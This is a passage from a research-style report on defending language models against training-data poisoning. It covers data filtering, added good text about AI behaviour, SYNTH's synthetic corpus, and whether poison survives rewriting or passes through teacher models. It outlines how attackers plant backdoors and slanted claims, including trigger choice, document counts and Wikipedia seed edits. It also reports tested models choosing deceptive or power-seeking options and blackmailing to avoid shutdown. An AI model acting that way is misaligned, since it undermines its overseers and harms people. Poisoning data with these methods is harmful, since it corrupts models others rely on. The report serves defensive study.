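Even when filtering out a subject, this tolerance has limits. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the text, a small increase in errors made a good filter much less effective. They also warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses.

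O'Brien and colleagues could also tolerate a filter that removed too much. Their strong filter deleted about nine documents for every one that the lenient setting would have removed. Most of the excess presumably came from neighbouring parts of biology, and the developer could decide whether that loss was acceptable. Poisoned documents need not belong to any one subject area. A page about violet teapots might sit among pages on pottery, gardening or anything else, and a developer who does not know the trigger has no reason to remove any of those pages. An attacker can also avoid any words known to be on a keyword list.

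Measuring how well the filter works is also harder. O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of papers that experts had sorted, while Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents and tested their classifiers on examples written by models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these examples. But when the team used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions on real data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful subject than one trained without a filter. The team suspects this happened because real documents differed too much from the test examples. A filter tested on sample poison could fail on real poison for the same reason.

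Parts of the method could still help with poison that has to mention a known subject. Praise for Marlow pencils has to name Marlow, so a developer could find every page that mentions the name and inspect or remove it. That would also catch honest reviews, and the developer would have to guess which names an attacker might promote. It may be worth doing for a short list of likely targets, such as election candidates or the developer's own products. A document that teaches an agent to download and run a program also has to describe that action in some form. A filter could flag such text for inspection, although it would flag ordinary installation instructions too.

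Without a keyword list to narrow the search, the classifier would have to check every document. Scaling up the team's figures gives a total of about 3.5% of the computing used for training, and perhaps less, since the documents it did check were probably longer than average. A developer could accept that much extra computing for a classifier that reliably recognised poison, so computing is not the main obstacle.

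Filtering by token could also remove a planted comment and keep the article above it, but only if the classifier can detect that kind of comment. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing tokens suppressed medical knowledge with less damage to knowledge of related biology than removing documents did.

The resistance to retraining does not extend to backdoors. Relearning a large technical subject takes a lot of text, but planting a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo took only 50 to 90 examples, and there is no reason to think that a model trained on filtered data would need many more. The result with unrelated Wikipedia text is more relevant, because it suggests that a developer who finds poison in a corpus would do better to remove it and train again than to suppress the behaviour afterwards, when ordinary fine-tuning might undo the suppression.

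## Removing or outweighing text about misbehaving AI

Stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control are the most obvious kind of misaligned web data. A developer can filter this material out, or leave it in and add text about AI systems that behave well. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches and found that adding good text worked much better than removing bad text. Tests on larger models have since given mixed results, and it is doubtful that the method would work against deliberate poisoning.

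The experiment tested a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. If a prompt to a base model begins "You are an AI" and describes a chance to avoid shutdown, the model predicts what an AI would do. Much of its training text on that subject comes from science fiction and papers about AI risk. If the AI systems in those texts usually resist shutdown, the model may resist too. Post-training would then have to overcome that tendency, and might fail in situations its examples do not cover.

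### Four sets of training data

Tice and colleagues compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on the same amounts of text as in the Deep Ignorance experiment. The baseline was that experiment's unfiltered model with new midtraining. For the second model, they removed most of the text about AI from the training data. For the other two, they kept the unfiltered data and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. These documents described AI systems facing a dilemma and choosing the bad option in one model's data and the good option in the other's.

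The filter was a handwritten blocklist that removed any document containing certain terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine along with a negative word such as "dangerous". It removed 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents, and the team repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the difference. The list caught all 230 documents about misbehaving AI in a labelled sample, but the team had designed it to catch those 230, so its recall on other text was probably lower. It also removed harmless material, such as a news report about a university's public discussion of military ethics.

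To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Articles and podcasts were the basis for 2,671 of the questions (64%). For each of these, about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

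The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The post-trained models had a system prompt that described them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, bad documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
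| Unfiltered, good documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Unfiltered, bad documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Unfiltered, good documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Filtered, good documents throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 45% is closer to chance than to a firm preference either way. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered base model was more biased towards one position than the other models were, which could explain part of the gap between it and the filtered model. Position bias pulls scores towards 50%, so it cannot explain the 67% that the base model reached with bad documents in midtraining. That makes the 67% better evidence that descriptions of AI change how a model predicts an AI will act.

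### Why adding worked better than removing

Training a model on little text about AI does not teach it how an AI should behave. The filtered base model's answers to personality questions were closer to chance than the other models', which Tice and colleagues take as a sign that it had not learned a clear pattern of how an AI system acts. The documents showing good AI behavior taught it one. Many of them also described the AI considering a bad option and explained why the AI rejected it, so the model learned about the temptation together with the reason for refusing it.

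Another reason is that the documents closely resembled the test. The team also tried adding about 880 million tokens of fiction to midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. This had much less effect than the 500 million tokens of good documents used in midtraining. The effect of the good documents did extend to the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. But those questions had the same author and two-option format as the article questions and covered similar risks, so the model did not have to generalize very far.

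Filtering added little once the good documents were in the data. It lowered the rate of bad choices from 9% to 4% in the base model and from 9% to 7% after post-training. This is a small improvement for removing nearly a tenth of the corpus, including much of what a model could learn about AI.

### What remained after post-training

Post-training narrowed the differences between models but did not remove them. With the same post-training and system prompt, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the model trained with good documents chose it 9% of the time. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left these rates roughly unchanged.

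However, the post-training was a weak baseline, because its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model from the Allen Institute for AI trained without any of these documents, chose the bad option only 8% of the time with the same prompt. Good documents are therefore one way to get a low score on this test, but better general training may work as well.

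Developers can use the method without retraining a model from scratch. Adding good documents only in midtraining used about a tenth as much synthetic text and gave 14% after post-training. Training the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them good documents, gave 9%, the same as adding good documents throughout.

General ability fell only slightly. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% with good documents throughout training, and to 47% when the team added them late. One of the largest drops was from 66% to 55%, on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The model with bad documents throughout scored 54% on the same test, so the drop had little to do with what the documents described. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

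### Whether seeing bad text makes a model easier to correct

Including documents about misbehaving AI throughout training lowered the post-trained model's rate of misbehaviour to 21%, compared with 34% for the baseline. Adding them only in midtraining raised the rate to 42%, as one would expect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer concept of it, which makes the behaviour easier to target in post-training.

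The main evidence for this idea comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The table shows how toxic the models' output was, on a 0–100 scale, after various attempts to reduce its toxicity.

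| Correction | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training to prefer better answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a concept while it writes. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

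*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that a concept shares its direction with nothing else, and a value of 1 means that it lies exactly along another concept's direction. When two directions overlap, pushing the model away from one concept also disturbs the other. In a toy model, giving the training data more examples of a rare pattern reduced its entanglement. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan, so steering had a better target.

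These results are reasonable evidence against removing all toxic text, but they don't establish a general rule. Ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points, and the benefit of steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. The models were also tested on 200 prompts designed to break their safeguards. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained with 4chan data, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

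The timing of these measures may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when measures such as rephrasing harmful text began. Starting them 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining, after a phase of safe text only, often produced the most robust models. But starting them at the beginning made it easier to steer the models towards safe output during generation.

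The evidence that bad examples help is weak for text about AI. The model trained with bad documents throughout came from a single training run, and its rate of bad choices fell sharply early in midtraining even though the share of bad documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain that fall. Their post-training data also contained little about deception or power-seeking, so it is unclear how it could have targeted those behaviours. The model trained on filtered data and good documents ended with a 7% rate of bad choices, so removing the original bad text did not make it harder to correct. Its training data still covered bad behaviour, because the good documents described it before rejecting it. A developer may be able to use such documents to teach a model about bad behaviour without keeping the original bad text.

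### Larger models and more realistic tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of the good documents, one on the same amount of the bad documents, and one on neither. All three then went through post-training in reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training.

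On the original two-option questions, the models ranked as expected, although the differences were smaller. On a varied set of chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. All three had similar average scores on tests in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more readily in later training. The documents might also just make the model better at recognising a test.

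Anthropic has had more success and uses the method in its products. Its researchers were trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people in a fictional test, in which the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to expectations from pretraining that guided the model's behavior where safety training had gaps. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude.

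Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed to those models' behaviour.

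The two companies' results may differ because Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents about the reasons for good behaviour and followed them with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI used the documents from the original experiment and left out safety training. Documents about good behaviour may work mainly by affecting what a model learns from later safety training. Consistent with this, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had trained on documents about different written guidelines.

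A small number of fine-tuning examples can greatly weaken that influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens that included documents about a fictional shipping office, where AI clerks assign crews according to a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest. When the fairest crew was no longer the cheapest, the model still chose it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%, although the resulting model endorsed the charter about as often when asked about it.

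Those 164 examples had an unusual advantage because the other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well. Real post-training would include many clear examples of the wanted behaviour. Even so, a few examples outweighed a large body of good text, and asking the model about its values did not reveal the change.

### Whether good text can outweigh poison

Tice and colleagues ran one test that resembles an attack, though they did not plant a backdoor in any of their models. They fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four main models showed the effect, including the one trained on millions of good documents, which recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the four was consistently more resistant than the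 others.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, reduced this effect with a different kind of document. They invented a token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on descriptions of AI systems that misbehave only when that token is present. They then included the token in the system prompt while fine-tuning on harmful advice, and left it out during testing. Bad behaviour on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%. The method did not work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one, and prompts resembling those used in fine-tuning could bring the behaviour back. Telling the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice worked about as well. Both methods require the developer to identify the bad data precisely, and a developer who could do that would usually do better to delete it.

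A backdoor is even harder to outweigh, because documents about well-behaved AI, like clean post-training data, would not contain its trigger. Planting one probably also takes far less text than changing a model's general character with bad documents, although the team did not look for the smallest amount that would have an effect. The bad documents that raised the post-trained model's rate to 42% totaled about 500 million tokens, more than 1,000 times the 420,000 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Bad documents also did more lasting harm in midtraining than when spread throughout training, which is a reason to vet midtraining data most carefully.

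Earlier work added clean text to counteract harmful samples in the training data. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, noticed that safe answers are more predictable to safety-trained models than harmful ones. To reinforce this tendency toward safe answers, they took ordinary questions and answers and had a model rewrite the answers repeatedly, keeping the most predictable versions that were still readable and useful. When 5% of a training set consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, adding an equal amount of rewritten text cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 81.5% to 23.5%.

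The models were finished ones that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, although the paper calls this training "pre-training". A model trained from scratch has no such preference to reinforce. The attack also had no trigger and targeted a behaviour that safety training already opposes. *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to protect a model before, during and after fine-tuning, and in the best case every response was safe. The method is useful for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it does not solve poisoning in pretraining.

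Adding text might work better against belief manipulation. Posts praising Marlow pencils and honest comparisons of pencil brands address the same question, so enough comparisons could outweigh the posts. But a developer would have to cover many subjects. Tice and colleagues used 500 million tokens about AI behaviour in midtraining. Using that many for each of a thousand subjects would take 500 billion tokens, as many as their models' entire pretraining. Much less may be enough, since Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. At that rate, a thousand subjects would take 14 billion tokens, which would be feasible for a large developer if it could guess which thousand to cover.

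## A corpus written entirely by models: SYNTH

SYNTH is a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, written by language models starting from a small set of Wikipedia articles. The French company Pleias, which also released Common Corpus, published SYNTH in November 2025 and described it in detail in *It's All Training* (2026). Most developers mix synthetic data with web text, but Pleias trained its models from scratch on synthetic data alone, in a single stage with no separate post-training. Its aims were efficiency, clear licensing and control over what a model learns, but SYNTH is also the closest anyone has come to testing whether a developer could avoid poisoned web text by having models write the whole corpus.

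### From an encyclopedia article to a training document

Pleias began with about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers list as the most important for an encyclopedia. It added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry, 3,727 Wikibooks pages (mostly recipes), and 130 documents on recent events, AI research and the models themselves. These texts are called seeds. Pleias used every section of the 10,000 most important articles on the list but only the opening summary of the other 40,000, which helped keep the seeds to about 80 million tokens.

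Small, specially trained models then turned the seeds into exercises. Pleias trained them on example outputs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, collected through 81,264 requests. One model, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, wrote questions about the seed passages. Software randomly chose each question's type, difficulty, language and style, as well as the kind of person asking. Pleias added these constraints because a single large model kept reusing a few phrasings, even with varied instructions. From a passage on volcanoes, for example, the pipeline might produce an expert's question in French about lava and a casual English one that wrongly assumes volcanoes exist only on islands. For one question in five, the right response was to decline, correct the user or express doubt.

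A second model receives the question, the seed passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the seeds. It writes step-by-step reasoning and an answer as if from memory, and uses symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain. The pipeline does this about 100 times for each seed passage.

Some of the other pipelines produce exercises in which the model answers from up to ten passages and cites them. Others extend existing model-written questions and answers into dialogues. For arithmetic, software changes the numbers in about 3,000 formal problems and recalculates the answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B writes the reasoning. The exercises also include multiple-choice questions, editing tasks and creative writing, such as stories that avoid a particular letter.

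The main protection against false statements is giving the generator the source passage. Pleias's release post, *SYNTH* (2025), adds that some pipelines used formal checks or a model acting as a judge, and that discarding poor reasoning improved results even though it left less data. Neither publication reports how often an answer departed from its passage. A classifier that rates educational value gave SYNTH an average of 2.23, compared with 1.21 for FineWeb, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a classifier of the same kind rated Poison Fountain's faulty text slightly above FineWeb's pages.

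### How the models compare with web-trained ones

Pleias trained models with 56 million, 321 million and 594 million parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 13.2 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 1 billion.

To find out how much the data mattered, Pleias trained the 594-million-parameter design on two other datasets for the same number of steps. One was English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and the other was a collection of educational PDFs from the web. Pleias then briefly post-trained both models so they could answer questions. The SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests, while the others scored 26.1% and 25.1%. On eight open-ended tests, it scored 24.3%, compared with 10.2% and 13.5% for the others.

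Guessing would give about 25% on the multiple-choice tests, so those tests detected almost no knowledge in the other two models. The comparison favours SYNTH in several ways. SYNTH is full of questions, answers and reasoning, while the other models saw such material only in post-training. Most developers use a general selection of web pages, and neither of the other datasets was one. The SYNTH model also took more than twice as much computing, even counting only a quarter of the computing used to write the corpus.

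The SYNTH results are more impressive when compared with those of finished models. The 594-million-parameter SYNTH model trained on 158 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the about 36 trillion used to train Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 0.6B scored only 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH models on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on the open-ended ones.

Pleias also tested factual precision by asking each model what it knew about 500 subjects from the seed articles. It had another model split the replies into separate claims, then compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. In the table, precision is the share of claims that the article supported, out of those it supported or contradicted. The last column also counts claims that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

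| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 56 million | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| SYNTH, 321 million | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| SYNTH, 594 million | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH, 13-billion mixture | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
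| OLMoE, 7-billion mixture | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The SYNTH models had an advantage because they were tested on the articles they had learned from. Even so, the largest was no more precise than OLMoE, a web-trained model that also uses about 1 billion parameters per token.

### Subjects outside the seeds

Pleias repeated the test on 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among the seeds. The SYNTH mixture model declined to answer on 67% of them, and OLMoE declined on 7%. On seed subjects, the rates were 20% and 1%. Some of the 600 titles still appeared in SYNTH in passing, but on the 302 that never did, the SYNTH model declined 74% of the time.

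A model that does not know an answer should decline, and declining could prompt a system to look the answer up. But the SYNTH model still tried to answer questions about a third of the unfamiliar subjects, and its precision on those attempts was 62%, compared with 81% for OLMoE. Its makers also had to teach it to decline, through the one question in five that called for doubt or refusal. *It's All Training* acknowledges that the makers of a fully synthetic corpus must engineer many behaviours that a model might otherwise pick up from ordinary text.

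The models also have large gaps in ability. Pleias left computer code out of SYNTH, along with tasks that require an agent to take many steps. The 594-million-parameter model could not use software tools until Pleias trained it on another 1.5 billion tokens. It answered only 1.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The exercises suit small models, and Pleias has not shown that the recipe would produce a large, capable one. In its release post, Pleias concedes that fully synthetic training will not yet build a "gpt-5 at home".

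### What an outsider could reach

Pleias did not test SYNTH against poisoning, so the case for it as a defence rests on its design. Neither publication describes planting a backdoor, altering a seed or looking for a trigger in the finished models. *It's All Training* says only that the pipeline does not depend on web-scraped data of uncertain provenance.

To poison SYNTH, an outsider has to alter a seed or influence one of the teachers. The seeds are few enough to review by hand. They contain roughly 60 million words, which would take one reviewer two and a half years to read at 250 words a minute. That is about half the work of reading 50,000 full articles. Reading the finished corpus would take about 1,000 times as long as reading the seeds. Pleias has attributed and republished the seed texts, so reviewers can check the exact text given to the generators.

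The audit would have to be thorough, because the pipeline multiplies whatever is in the seeds. If each passage produces about 100 documents, three poisoned passages could produce 300, more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. Spot checks would not be enough. If three of the 58,698 articles were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of including any of them.

Wikipedia publishes its list of important articles, so an attacker would know which ones to target. Editors probably watch those articles closely, but Carlini and colleagues showed that a well-timed edit could enter a snapshot before anyone reversed it. Fewer editors may watch the recipes and specialised articles.

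The seed set also has to grow as the model becomes more useful. When Pleias adapted its 594-million-parameter model to telecommunications, the model's score on a test of the subject rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Adapting it to this one industry took about 93 million tokens of new seed text, more than the whole original set. *It's All Training* suggests the rest of Wikipedia as a natural source of further seeds. English Wikipedia is about 9 billion tokens, and reading it at the same speed would take around 280 reviewers one year. That is expensive but possible for a large company, and far less work than reading a web corpus.

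### Teachers that learned from the web

Even a perfect audit of the seeds would not check the teacher models. *It's All Training* describes the small Gemma and Qwen models in its comparisons as trained on trillions of tokens of curated web data, and SYNTH's generators come from the same families. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly trained on web data too. SYNTH therefore adds a step between the web and the student model, and its safety depends on what gets through that step.

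The teachers also shape much more than the wording, including which facts the questions cover, how the reasoning proceeds and when the text expresses doubt. For creative writing, Pleias chose the constraints independently of the seed topics, so a reviewer has no source passage to compare with the result. Pleias has not released the code that generated the corpus, which makes it harder for others to rerun the process with a different teacher and compare the results.

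A developer could try to avoid web-trained teachers. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes training the generator on the same corpus the student will learn from, with no outside model. If that corpus were well vetted, the generator would have learned only from vetted text. But training a competent generator takes more text than people could read.

Untrained networks can also generate useful training data, though not readable text. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 65 million tokens from networks with random weights. The model then needed up to 49% less natural text to reach the same performance as without this step when some of that text was random noise. They did not test deliberate poison, which is not random.

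### Loss of quality and variety

The main objection to training on model-written text is that it makes models worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained on earlier models' output lose rare events first and then become steadily narrower, an effect called model collapse (*Context Collapse*, 2026). Any finite sample of a model's output may omit uncommon words or ideas, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn them.

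*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple statistical model in which synthetic data completely replaces real data in each generation. After *T* generations, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

1 − exp(−*cT*²)

where a distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, 1 means they do not overlap, and *c* does not depend on *T*. At first, this bound grows roughly with the square of the number of generations. Keeping even 1% real data changes the picture.

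Later work identified other ways to avoid collapse. *Escaping Collapse* describes a training procedure that needs very little curation and converges on the best possible model even if almost all the non-synthetic data is poor. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data did much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. *Context Collapse*, however, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Developers have since trained strong models on far higher proportions, so that result cannot hold for every kind of model-written text.

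Some remedies for model collapse do not protect against poisoning. Adding human-written text usually means adding web text, which outsiders can poison. Checking answers removes incorrect ones, but a correct answer can still come with a trigger or a slanted recommendation. As a compromise, SYNTH uses human writing in its seeds but trains the student model only on text generated from them.

One study appears to have found a widely applicable limit on synthetic data, which would be a serious problem for SYNTH. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines Pythia models fine-tuned on mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data. It reports that performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data, and fell by 8% to 15% above 30%. The detailed results are less consistent. At 30%, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores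 fell by 5% to 22%, depending on the task. The paper also gives that model's mathematics score after one round of training as 19.3% in one place and 23.8% in another, so the exact threshold deserves little weight.

The decline is believable and does not contradict SYNTH. Du and colleagues had each model write its own training examples and deliberately left them unfiltered. A model that solved only 24% of mathematics problems presumably wrote many wrong solutions, which replaced good examples from outside. SYNTH's student models learned from larger models that were given the source passage, and software calculated the arithmetic answers. The quality of synthetic data relative to the text it replaces probably matters more than its share of the training data.

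SYNTH's variety is harder to judge. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) summarises evidence that training only on synthetic text at best passes on errors and biases, and at worst erases linguistic diversity. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 mostly on synthetic textbooks, then returned to including web data for later Phi models. *It's All Training* attributes this change to the reliance on a single kind of document, which SYNTH's random constraints and many exercise types are meant to avoid. SYNTH's test scores suggest this worked well enough for answering questions, but they do not measure the range of styles or opinions a model can produce. Pleias estimates that models can ultimately predict SYNTH's text more accurately than text from Wikipedia or the PDFs. This could mean SYNTH is easier to learn from, or only that it is more uniform.

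### How much synthetic text developers use

Several developers of large open models reported using trillions of synthetic tokens in 2025 and 2026. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi used about 10 trillion in a corpus of 22 trillion (45%), according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, produced for training mixes of up to 20 trillion. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained its largest model on 20 trillion tokens. Filtered and model-written web pages together made up about 49% of the first training phase and 38% of the second. Many frontier laboratories also generate their own datasets, but *It's All Training* notes that none is public.

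These developers still used the web as source material. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens made for Arcee were rephrased web text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model rewrite pages from 110 Common Crawl batches, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Every page that passed the quality filter became a seed, and NVIDIA used five rewriting prompts, so one planted page could turn into several documents. There were too many seeds for anyone to audit them as a reviewer could audit SYNTH's.

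Many developers also rely on the same few teacher models. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used for *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's released data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes reusing another NVIDIA dataset, written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, and SYNTH's arithmetic reasoning also came from Qwen3. A hidden flaw in Qwen3 that carried over into its writing could therefore reach the models of several developers who had never worked together.

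## What poison survives when a model writes the training data

Having a model write the training data removes some kinds of poison and passes on others. Rewriting a page removes most gibberish and most meaningless triggers but keeps most false claims. If the model writing the data (the teacher) has an ordinary backdoor, its answers to normal questions rarely reveal it. The hardest case for a developer is a general preference in the teacher, which can pass to the model trained on its text (the student) even when that text looks harmless.

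### Rewriting poisoned pages

Developers such as NVIDIA have models rephrase web pages, and some of those pages may contain planted comments. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments get past web filters, also tested whether the comments survive rewriting. They put four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of rewritten pages that still contained the poison.

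| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| A question with a trigger, answered with random characters | The trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question with a trigger, followed by the same question again | A phrase repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, and an answer that complies | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same request and answer | The harmful content | 70.0% |
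| A claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

The paraphrasing model's task was to express the same content in good English. It could leave out random characters, which have no content, repeated sentences, which add nothing to the first copy, and meaningless triggers, which look like typing errors. But a claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault is the content of its paragraph, so a model that left it out would be doing the task badly.

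Rewriting is therefore a useful defence against backdoors with meaningless triggers. If 6.7% of the triggers survive, an attacker has to get about 3,700 poisoned documents to the rewriting step for 250 to come out with their triggers intact. An attacker could respond by choosing a meaningful trigger. The poison that worked best on command-line agents was technical prose about an ordinary type of file path, and a faithful paraphrase of a software manual has to keep its file paths and commands. Graf and colleagues did not test this kind of poison, but it would probably survive about as often as the claims did.

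Rewriting may make poisoning with false claims worse. If each of NVIDIA's five rewrites of a page had a 65.3% chance of keeping a planted claim, the claim would appear in about 3.3 new documents on average. The wording would differ in each, so a search for duplicates would probably miss them.

The test covered one paraphrasing model and one prompt, and Graf and colleagues did not train a model on the rewritten pages. A developer could also prompt the rewriting model to drop claims it classifies as false. That might work for a claim about gravity in Australia, but few facts would settle whether Marlow pencils are the best.

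### A poisoned teacher and ordinary questions

Developers also have teacher models answer questions from scratch, and in that case the poison may be in the teacher. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on data that was 2% poison. Some of the teachers had a backdoor, while others had learned to praise a politician, recommend one technology company or give the wrong value for a mathematical constant. The team had each teacher answer ordinary questions and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

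The poison had clearly worked on most of the teachers. Teachers with any of five kinds of backdoor, for example, complied with 85% to 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. But the planted content appeared in at most 0.12% of the answers that these teachers wrote as training data. The paper's text reports a share below 0.1% for conventional poison in general, but its detailed results go higher, with one case at 1.1% and the rest below 0.5%.

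This is because few of the questions concerned the poisoned subjects. Liang and colleagues examined three public collections with 4.3 million questions in total. In a general collection of 939,343 questions, 0.09% concerned one of the poisoned subjects and 0.24% concerned another. The share was 0.23% in a collection about safety and practically zero among 3.2 million reasoning questions. Poisoning the teacher more heavily does not change these shares, because the attacker does not choose the questions.

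The paper concludes that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poisoning. This seems right for backdoors, since public questions almost never contain a meaningless trigger, but less certain for beliefs. In a collection of 939,343 questions, 0.24% is about 2,250. If a teacher slanted its answers to all of them, the student would get nine times as many slanted documents as the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. A developer may also want questions about everything, as with SYNTH, whose teachers had to write about many more people and places than a typical user asks about. Giving the teacher a source passage, as SYNTH's makers did, should limit how far it can slant an answer.

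Poison designed to spread is more likely to survive. Liang and colleagues created some that appeared in more than half of a teacher model's answers to unrelated questions. But poison that common is easy to notice, because a developer who read twenty random answers would almost certainly see it several times.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Liang and colleagues counted only poison that was visible in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

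1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
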